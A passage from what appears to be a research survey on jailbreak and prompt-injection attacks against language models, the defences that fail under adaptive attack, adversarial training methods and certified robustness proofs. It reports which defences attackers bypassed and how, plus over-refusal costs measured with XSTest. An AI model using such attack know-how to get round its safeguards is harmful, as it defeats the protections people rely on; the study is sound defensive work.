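A tester can avoid mismatched items by attacking the model directly, but the result then depends on how good the attack is. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, examined this problem when chat models were new. They tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic word or phrase. ARCA generalises HotFlip, the gradient-based forerunner of the synonym attacks, so these methods are closely related to word-level attacks.

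The attacks could change up to 30 tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. The low rate could mean that safety training had made Vicuna robust or that the attacks were too weak to find its failures.

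Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of inputs through GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce particular harmless continuations, each with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could find inputs that produced the same continuations. A perfect attack would have solved every case. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

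The known solutions were all for GPT-2, because brute force on the chat models would have taken too much compute, so the experiment doesn't prove that Vicuna had failures the attacks missed. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks this weak on an easier model are unlikely to work on a harder one, even if the harder one isn't robust. If so, the low success rates against Vicuna are weak evidence of safety.

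Carlini and colleagues had another reason to suspect hidden failures. When they attacked chat models that also accept images, and altered the image instead of the text, they succeeded every time. An attacker can change an image in tiny steps, which makes searching for a successful attack much easier than with words. They conjectured that better text attacks would break chat models too.

Synonym attacks could be checked in the same way if the attacker may change at most two words, because a computer can then test every version of a text. A researcher could find every text for which changing one or two words fools the model, then count how many of those texts TextFooler succeeds on under the same limit. This would give the attack's miss rate, which can't be calculated from an ordinary success rate.

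### Twelve defences and their reported scores

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero after testing them with either fixed lists of known attacks or small-budget searches that were not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and ran them with large amounts of computing power. They used three kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best, and checked the successes by hand to rule out any that only exploited flaws in the automatic scoring. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

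| How the defence works | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
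| Runs a hidden check for signs of an attack | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Runs a hidden check for signs of an attack | MELON | 76–95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. MetaSecAlign, a training-based defence, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, which rose to 96% under an adaptive attack.

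An attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew its full design succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from persistent searching, and the rest from knowing what to avoid.

Human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected group, while automated search broke 69%. This compares a large crowd with one method, since a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it. But one successful attack may be enough to defeat a defense. The result also means that automated attacks, even adaptive ones, can miss failures that people find.

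Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. When they tested detectors, they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. They think detectors still have some practical value because they stop careless attackers. The findings refute the claim that these defences reduce attack success to near zero, but they don't show how much of the traffic on a real service would get through.

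### Fixed defences and random ones

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave their attacker full access to the model and its defence. They tested three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50 harmful requests, and measured robustness as the share of requests that a model still refused under attack.

Some of the defences treated the same input the same way every time. These deterministic defences included a filter for unnatural text and several kinds of protective instructions. The others randomly masked or replaced words or characters in the input before the model read it.

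| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic defences | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random character changes | 62% | 68% | 64% |

With 50 requests, a measured rate of 0% could mean a true rate of up to about 6%. A simple program also identified refusals by looking for certain phrases, so some answers counted as failures may not have been useful to an attacker. Even so, the deterministic defences added almost no protection.

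Vicuna's result supports the 2023 conjecture. Earlier attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against a version of the model, but under the stronger attack it never refused. One study counted toxic words and the other counted answers to harmful requests, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a tester who relied on the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

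The random defences look much better, but Chen and colleagues call the robustness figures for them a loose upper bound. They expect the true robustness to be low because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change how a request reads. The defences' random changes make the model's response vary between tries, which makes it harder to detect whether an attacker's edit helped. A failed search may therefore reflect noise rather than a strong defence. For this reason, Chen and colleagues also calculate certificates for random defences, which provide a lower bound on robustness.

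They also measured how easily a tester can get a misleading result against a deterministic defence. With the filter for unnatural text protecting Llama 3, a search limited to 100 steps succeeded 88% of the time. When the search ignored the filter, its success rate fell to 8%. A developer who ran that version would have reported that the defence stops 92% of attacks. With 500 steps instead of 100, the search that accounted for the filter succeeded 99% of the time.

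### Prompt injection under both kinds of test

Most of these comparisons pair a developer's own figures with results from someone else's attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran both the fixed and the adaptive tests themselves. They protected a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with seven defences in turn, including Spotlighting, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The model worked as an agent, using tools for tasks such as banking and booking travel, and some of the material it read contained injected instructions.

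The static attacks were fixed texts from a benchmark. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker could observe what the agent did and revise the injected text, but had no access to the model's parameters. For each defence, He and colleagues took the most successful attack of each kind. Across the defences, these attacks succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when static and 41.8% when adaptive. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strong under static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against this group up to 50% of the time.

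He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, part of the gap between static and adaptive results comes from the choice of cases. Static results on those 40 would show whether they were.

However, the figures may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because each peak comes from a single attack method and such an attacker would try several. The 2019 guide to testing defences recommends counting a case as broken if any of the methods breaks it, which would give a rate at least as high.

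The adaptive rates are also much lower than the 95% and 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against MELON and MetaSecAlign. The target models and test cases differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but attackers described as "adaptive" clearly vary widely in strength. A low success rate under an adaptive attack is only an upper bound on robustness. This is also true of He and colleagues' own training-based defence, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

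### Are such attackers realistic?

A developer might object that nobody outside the company has the model's parameters, a full description of the defence and unlimited computing power. A defence that fails against an attacker who has all three might still work well against real attackers. Limits on attackers do matter. When Przybyła and colleagues allowed only 50 tries per text, BERT-Attack never fooled BERT on long news articles.

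Chen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their near-zero results don't make the defences useless, since practical attackers usually know less. They test the worst case because, they argue, it gives the strongest possible guarantee. If no attack within a threat model can succeed, a defender doesn't have to guess how skilled attackers are or what they will invent next. They also want to learn how the networks themselves behave, apart from the strengths and flaws of the available attacks.

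Carlini and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to make a similar argument. An engineer may want to know how the car behaves in the worst possible situation, even if nobody would ever try to make it crash. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the attacker is realistic.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to find out whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and also assume plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't pass a test only because the tester was weak. A defence can still be secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as with encryption. But they think a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours has no comparable protection.

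Some of the evidence also comes from attackers with limited information about the systems they attacked. The contestants were in this position and still succeeded in every scenario. The adaptive attackers in He and colleagues' experiment saw only the agent's behaviour. Some real attackers may see even less, since someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what an agent did after reading it.

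These replies justify the tests as a way to find out whether a defence can fail. They do little to help a developer estimate how often it will fail, which depends on how many people attack a service, how many tries they get and the resources each try takes. Nasr and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how efficiently an attacker could get the same results.

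## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training to find inputs on which it fails, and teaches it to give the right answer on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, call this the most successful approach for image classifiers. For text, its success depends heavily on which attack the model faces afterwards. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, for example, succeeded at least 96% of the time against three defences trained on examples of attacks.

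### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss as small as possible, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Adversarial training uses the largest loss within each input's perturbation set instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x' \in B(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters and *L* for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the version of each training text with the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the versions it finds.

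For images, a program can approximate the maximum loss quickly. The gradient shows how to change every pixel at once to increase the loss. The program takes a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats this a few times. Every step produces a valid picture. With text, such a step rarely lands on a real word, so the program has to choose among whole words, and the best choice for one word can depend on the others.

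Suppose each word in the review "Truly dull film" has two possible synonyms: "really" and "genuinely", "boring" and "drab", "movie" and "picture". With three options in each position, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 variants, including the original. Suppose also that a classifier gives the original a score of 0.90 for negative sentiment, and that the loss is the negative logarithm of that score, or 0.11. Checking all 27 variants shows that "Genuinely boring picture" has the highest loss, 1.20, with a score of 0.30. Adversarial training would then adjust the model to reduce that loss.

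A greedy search like TextFooler's might settle on "drab" and never try "boring" with "picture", so the model would never train on its worst failure. (The scores are invented.)

A text of normal length has far too many variants to check them all, so the developer has to rely on a search to find the most damaging one. That variant also changes as the model learns, so the developer has to keep repeating the search.

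### Training classifiers on reworded texts

The simplest method is to attack a trained model, add the examples that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and train again. Several inventors of word-level attacks did this and showed that the retrained model resisted their own attack better. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, call this result "hardly surprising". Wang and colleagues add that slow attacks can't supply enough examples, and that examples should be generated against the current model rather than an earlier version.

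Yoo and Qi designed A2T, a faster attack to run during training. A2T ranks all the words in a text with a single gradient calculation, while TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Before each of three rounds of training, they used A2T to produce new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set, then trained on these and the original texts together. Producing more examples did not make the model more robust.

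The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training. PSO, another word-replacement attack, takes its substitutes from a dictionary of word meanings.

| Attack | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Business reviews | Entailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
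| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training on A2T's examples cut A2T's success rate by 37% to 71%. Other attacks also became less successful on long film reviews, but on short reviews and entailment most of them worked almost as well as before. A2T limits changes in meaning more strictly than TextFooler does, so its examples probably don't prepare the model for TextFooler's looser replacements. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the three kinds of review, for example from 94.0% to 94.5% on long film reviews, and fell by 0.1 points on entailment.

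Testing only on a fixed set of altered texts would have made the adversarially trained model look much safer. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the original BERT, and the trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler on the trained model itself, the attack succeeded 66% of the time.

The quality of the examples also matters. When Yoo and Qi tried a second version of A2T, in which BERT generates the replacements, clean accuracy on entailment fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. They suspect that many of BERT's replacements change a text's meaning. If the change makes the original label wrong, training on the text teaches the model a mistake.

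### Moving through word vectors

Wang and colleagues found a way to use gradients and still end up with real words. For each synonym, their program multiplies the step from the original word's vector to the synonym's vector by the gradient:

$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = (\hat{w} - w)\cdot\nabla_{w} L$$

Suppose word vectors had only two numbers and the gradient at "dull" were (2, −1). If moving to "drab" changes the vector by (0.3, 0.1), the estimated rise is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If moving to "boring" changes it by (0.1, −0.2), the estimate is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so "drab" ranks higher. A single gradient calculation gives estimates for every synonym of every word. The program makes the swap with the highest estimate, then recalculates and repeats until the label flips. This method produced 200 adversarial examples about 20 times faster on average than the next fastest synonym attack.

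This speed allowed Wang and colleagues to produce new examples throughout training. They also penalised the model for giving different outputs for a text and its altered version. On news topic classification, a convolutional network's accuracy under the strongest of five attacks rose from 30% to 88%, while its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 92.3% to 91.8%. Without the penalty, accuracy under attack reached only 75%. Methods that improve adversarial training for images did not always work for text. One, TRADES, left accuracy under the strongest attack at 29%, no better than without a defence.

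These results are much better than Yoo and Qi's, and they held for attacks not used in training. But all five attacks replaced words with near-synonyms, the tests covered 200 texts per dataset, and the networks had older, smaller architectures than BERT.

### Classifiers trained against people

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) examines whether adversarial training can prevent every serious failure. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier is meant to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through, and people did much of the searching for these failures. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier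 project [Redwood Research]*, a follow-up post, the original aim was a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell.

The attackers could write anything, so there was no perturbation set. Ziegler and colleagues added examples in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, most of them aimed at getting an injury past the classifier.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples, which produced 12,514 more.
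- Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and listed replacements by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score.

The tool works much like a word-level attack, but a person decides whether each replacement makes sense and other people check the label. The researchers then measured how long contractors needed to find a failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
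| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, but the tool removed most of that gain. Someone using the tool against the trained classifier needed 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for someone without it against the untrained one.

The remaining failures tended to be less blatant. In one of the worst for the untrained classifier, a character's injured hand turned out to be his only one. In one of the worst for the trained classifier, a character saw her father in the afterlife, which implied that he had died. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases like this, but researchers on the team used the tool to find more direct injuries.

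The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Among 2,447 injuries in a random sample, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. A moderation filter could not be this strict, because blocking a quarter of harmless posts would make it unusable.

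### From classifiers to chat models

Adversarial training of a chat model usually aims to make it refuse harmful requests however the user words them. In a common version, the developer trains the model to make a harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. For an altered request *x′*, this means minimising

$$\log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid x') - \log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x')$$

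The developer also trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

An early method, R2D2, trains models on requests that end in a string of tokens chosen by GCG. GCG is an attack that uses gradients to pick promising tokens, tests them and keeps the best. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later method, reports that R2D2 takes more than 100 GPU hours for a seven-billion-parameter model.

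In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues developed continuous adversarial training, which adds small changes directly to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The changed vectors don't have to match any text, so the method can use the gradient to choose the changes, as attacks on image models do, instead of searching for tokens. Latent adversarial training, which Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues developed the same year, changes the numbers in the model's hidden layers instead.

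These methods need much less computation. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied the continuous method to five models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a technique that adjusts only part of the model. This took 13 to 17 minutes per model.

But attackers type words, and many successful jailbreaks rewrite the request completely, so a small region around the embeddings of the original request may contain nothing like them. MixAT first paraphrases the request using a fixed set of persuasion strategies called PAP, then changes the embeddings of the paraphrase. It takes about as long to run as the continuous method. A version that also trains on GCG strings takes eight times as long.

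*MixAT* compared these methods on Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with "any attack" meaning that at least one of seven attacks worked on a request. The last column gives scores on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse because they sound dangerous.

| Training | GCG | Paraphrases (PAP) | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest |
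| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous | 5% | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Latent, version KL | 45% | 62.5% | 80% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent, version SFT | 20% | 30% | 15% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

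R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but only about a third of the paraphrases. Training on paraphrases alone protected better against paraphrases than against GCG. MixAT did well against both, and against other attacks not used in its training. The test used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The researchers trained both latent versions themselves, and the original developers might have got better results. The SFT version also lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 56.2% to 22.9%.

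The attack success rates are hard to interpret without the last column, because a model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on every attack. R2D2 comes closest to refusing everything. Training on GCG strings made MixAT more robust but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adversarial training barely affected the clean accuracy of classifiers, but it often makes chat models less useful.

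### Harmful requests missing from the training data

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain why robust models may still fail on simple rewordings. A model may refuse a request that ends in a carefully optimised string, yet answer when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The attack used in training may miss the worst version of a request, or the training requests may not cover the ways people ask for harmful things. Most earlier work dealt only with the first.

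DAT uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer, this model fills in requests that could have led to it. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, DAT generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the model being protected. It then applied continuous adversarial training to these requests. Most of the extra computation goes into generating and judging the candidates, of which there are about 100,000.

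Hu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 with 100 harmful requests. Their attacks included best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request, and inpainting, which gets its requests from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
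| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion requests, unchanged embeddings | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT reported attack success rates below 20% for any attack. One new attack raised the figure to 77%, although the models and requests were not all the same. DAT did much better, but it had the advantage that its training requests came from the same generation method as the inpainting attack. The five attacks did not include translation or the past tense, the examples that motivated the work. DAT also reduced the model's XSTest score from 66% to 46%, about as much as the continuous method and MixAT did.

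Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated requests differs from that on real ones by at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the largest possible loss and *ε* measures how far the generated requests differ from real ones. The proof assumes a value for *ε*, which nobody can calculate without knowing every way that people might ask for harmful content. Their experiment gives more direct support, as the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22% when they increased the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16.

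### Why changes to embeddings might help

Fu and Wang, writing in April 2026, tried to explain why training on vectors that match no text would protect a model against real text. They studied a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps, which solves linear regression problems from examples in its input. The attacker changes the last *M* of *N* examples, each by at most *ρ*. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

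$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

where *ε* is the size of the embedding changes used in training. The numbers *σ<sub>i</sub>* describe how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and *σ*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest of them. If they stay the same, a larger *ε* lowers the limit on the error. But an upper limit can fall without the error itself falling, and a chat model is far more complicated than this one.

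The formula also suggests that a robust model should stretch its input roughly equally in all directions. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for uneven stretching to the continuous method, which lengthened training by one to three and a half minutes. They tested six models against six attacks, using 100 harmful requests.

The penalty had mixed results. For Llama 2, it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. For Vicuna, most attacks succeeded slightly more often, but the model was much more useful than after the standard continuous method. A judge preferred its answers to an older reference model's 65% of the time, compared with 37% after the standard method and 77% before any adversarial training. For Mistral, this preference rate fell from 91% to 16% with the standard method and to 29% with the penalty.

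The penalty may not explain these differences, because Fu and Wang also gave the safety part of training a weight of 0.1 in their version and 0.5 in the standard one. A lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, which surprised Fu and Wang.

### More weight on the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May, kept the attacks of existing methods and changed how training combines the losses. The usual objective takes the worst version of each request but then averages over requests, so a few very bad failures can have little effect on the total. Their method, WARDEN, gives each request a weight that grows exponentially with its loss:

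$$w_i \propto e^{L_i/\tau}$$

Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. With *τ* = 10, the fourth gets 33%, and with *τ* = 1 it gets 95%. WARDEN adjusts *τ* during training. If the weights become too uneven, the model learns from only a few examples and becomes less robust.

Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to the continuous method, to a variant called CAPO and to MixAT. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, asked directly or altered by GCG, human-written jailbreaks or the automated attack AutoDAN. On Mistral, adding WARDEN to the continuous method lowered the average success rate of these attacks from 10.0% to 5.6%, and adding it to CAPO lowered the rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. They say WARDEN requires little extra computation.

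Some of the gains came from refusing too much. On Zephyr, WARDEN reduced CAPO's average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model's score on 40 simple, harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version cut Llama 3's average to zero and its score on the harmless questions from 100% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues averaged over attacks, which gives a lower figure than counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds. They did not test inpainting, the attack that had broken MixAT, and they acknowledge that giving known failures extra weight doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

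### Model size and computing power

All these chat models are small by the standards of late 2026. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) examined whether larger models are easier to defend. It mainly covered classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as spotting spam and judging film reviews. The attacks, which included GCG, added a short string of tokens to each text.

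Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and the original data. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and to below 5% with more rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

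Howe and colleagues then compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep a 2% success rate. If each doubling made the attacker use 1.4 times as much, for example, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation and the attacker only about 29 times as much.

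Howe and colleagues compared the compute needed for attack and defence, and the comparison looked better for the defender as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from experiments that used GCG for both the attack and the adversarial training. A training method that needs less compute, such as latent adversarial training, could favour the defender, while a new kind of attack would favour the attacker.

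### Protection against new attacks

Howe and colleagues also tested how far the protection extends. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds a different kind of string. When they inserted the GCG string near the end of the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

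Together with the results for A2T, R2D2 and MixAT, this is strong evidence that adversarial training helps against attacks like those used in training. Protection against new kinds of attack is partial and hard to predict, because the training objective covers only the chosen perturbation set. Even a model that met that objective perfectly could fail on any input outside the set, and for chat models nobody can list all the inputs that matter. Training directly on a proven bound avoids the risk of a weak search, but the proof still covers only a stated set of perturbations.

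Defenders can reply that making attacks harder is valuable in itself. Ziegler and colleagues use the time needed to find a failure as a measure of success, and Howe and colleagues similarly use the attacker's computation. This makes sense against people who attack for profit. In the experiments described earlier, getting a reworded spam message past GPT-4o cost about 15 cents. If training doubled that cost, a spammer who earned 20 cents per message would lose money.

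Longer search times deter attackers less when they need only one success or can share what they find. Others can copy a jailbreak in seconds even if it took 44 minutes to find, and it may work until the developer retrains the model. Doubling the search time also falls far short of Ziegler and colleagues' goal of having no catastrophic failures.

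## Proofs of robustness by bounding the network's outputs

Adversarial training relies on a search for attacks, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Checking every allowed version of a text would take too long. The median film review that Jia and colleagues used had 10<sup>31</sup> allowed versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 300 trillion years to get through them. One review had 10<sup>271</sup> versions.

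Interval bound propagation calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's score for every allowed version of the text. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, no allowed substitution can change the label, and the text is certified as robust.

### From a box of word vectors to a range of scores

For each position in the text, the program takes the vectors of the original word and all its allowed substitutes, and notes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors. The program then passes the ranges through the network one operation at a time:

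- **Linear layers** multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. To get the highest possible output, the program uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. It does the reverse for the lowest output.
- **Activation functions** such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never fall when their input rises, so the program only has to apply them to both ends of the range.
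- **Products** of two uncertain numbers have their extremes among the four products of the endpoints.
- **Softmax** turns a set of scores into shares that add up to 1. A word's share is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible.

Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the allowed words for a one-word text are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 3). The network's score is 2*a* − *b*, so the true scores are 0, 3 and 0. In the box around these points, *a* ranges from 1 to 2 and *b* from 1 to 3. The lowest score in the box is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and the highest is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

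If the network labels a text positive whenever the score is above −0.5, it gives all three words the same label and is robust. But the calculated range extends down to −1, so the proof fails. The score of −1 comes from the corner (1, 3), where there is no word. The box includes that corner because it is based on the range of each coordinate separately, without regard to which values occur together.

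A range is called loose if it is wider than the true one. To reduce looseness, Jia and colleagues added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that a box fits each group of substitutes more closely. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development film reviews.

### Training on the bound

A developer can also train the network to make its own ranges narrow. The same interval calculation gives an upper bound on the loss over all allowed versions of a text, and Jia and colleagues minimised a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss:

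$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\kappa\,U_\theta(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the loss on the original text, *U* is the upper bound, and *κ* sets the balance between them. The bound is never lower than the true maximum loss, whereas the loss that an attack finds can be. Reducing the bound far enough therefore guarantees correct answers on the training text and all its versions. Jia and colleagues started with tiny boxes and enlarged them during training. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered a convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points.

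The tests covered film reviews and entailment. In the entailment task, the attacker could change only the second sentence. Under the genetic attack, the best network trained on the bound had 75% accuracy on each task. In the table, each range runs from the share of texts with a certificate to the accuracy under attack.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | Random rewordings added | Training on the bound |
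| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, averaged word vectors | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |
| Entailment, summed word vectors | 2.3–40.5% | 7.7–68.5% | 72.7–75.0% |
| Entailment, attention | 1.4–40.3% | 1.4–70.8% | 72.4–73.7% |

On entailment, training on random rewordings seems to give almost as high an accuracy under attack as training on the bound. But the certificates cover at most 7.7% of the texts, so a stronger attack might do much more damage.

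The LSTM, a recurrent network, did worst on film reviews. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds can become looser along its long chain of calculations.

Computing the certificates for 1,000 film reviews took five seconds on the convolutional network trained with the bounds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Training with the bounds took two to four times as long as usual.

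A bigger drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered text. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on film reviews, and the simpler network's fell from 83% to 79% on entailment. The convolutional network reached only 86% even on the reviews it was trained on, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

The remaining failures were easier to anticipate. The bound-trained network had been more than 70% confident about the original review in only 14% of the cases where the genetic attack fooled it, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. A service that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch more of these failures.

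### Typing errors and a check against the truth

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) developed a similar method at the same time in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their attacker could replace a few words with synonyms, or a few characters with neighbours on the keyboard.

A box represents a limit of three changes poorly, because any character could be one of the three. The box has to allow a change at every position, so it also includes texts in which every character has changed. Huang and colleagues instead took all the versions with exactly one change and moved each three times as far from the original. A text with three changes is the average of three of these stretched points, so it lies inside the shape they span. Their method passes each point through the first layer and uses boxes after that.

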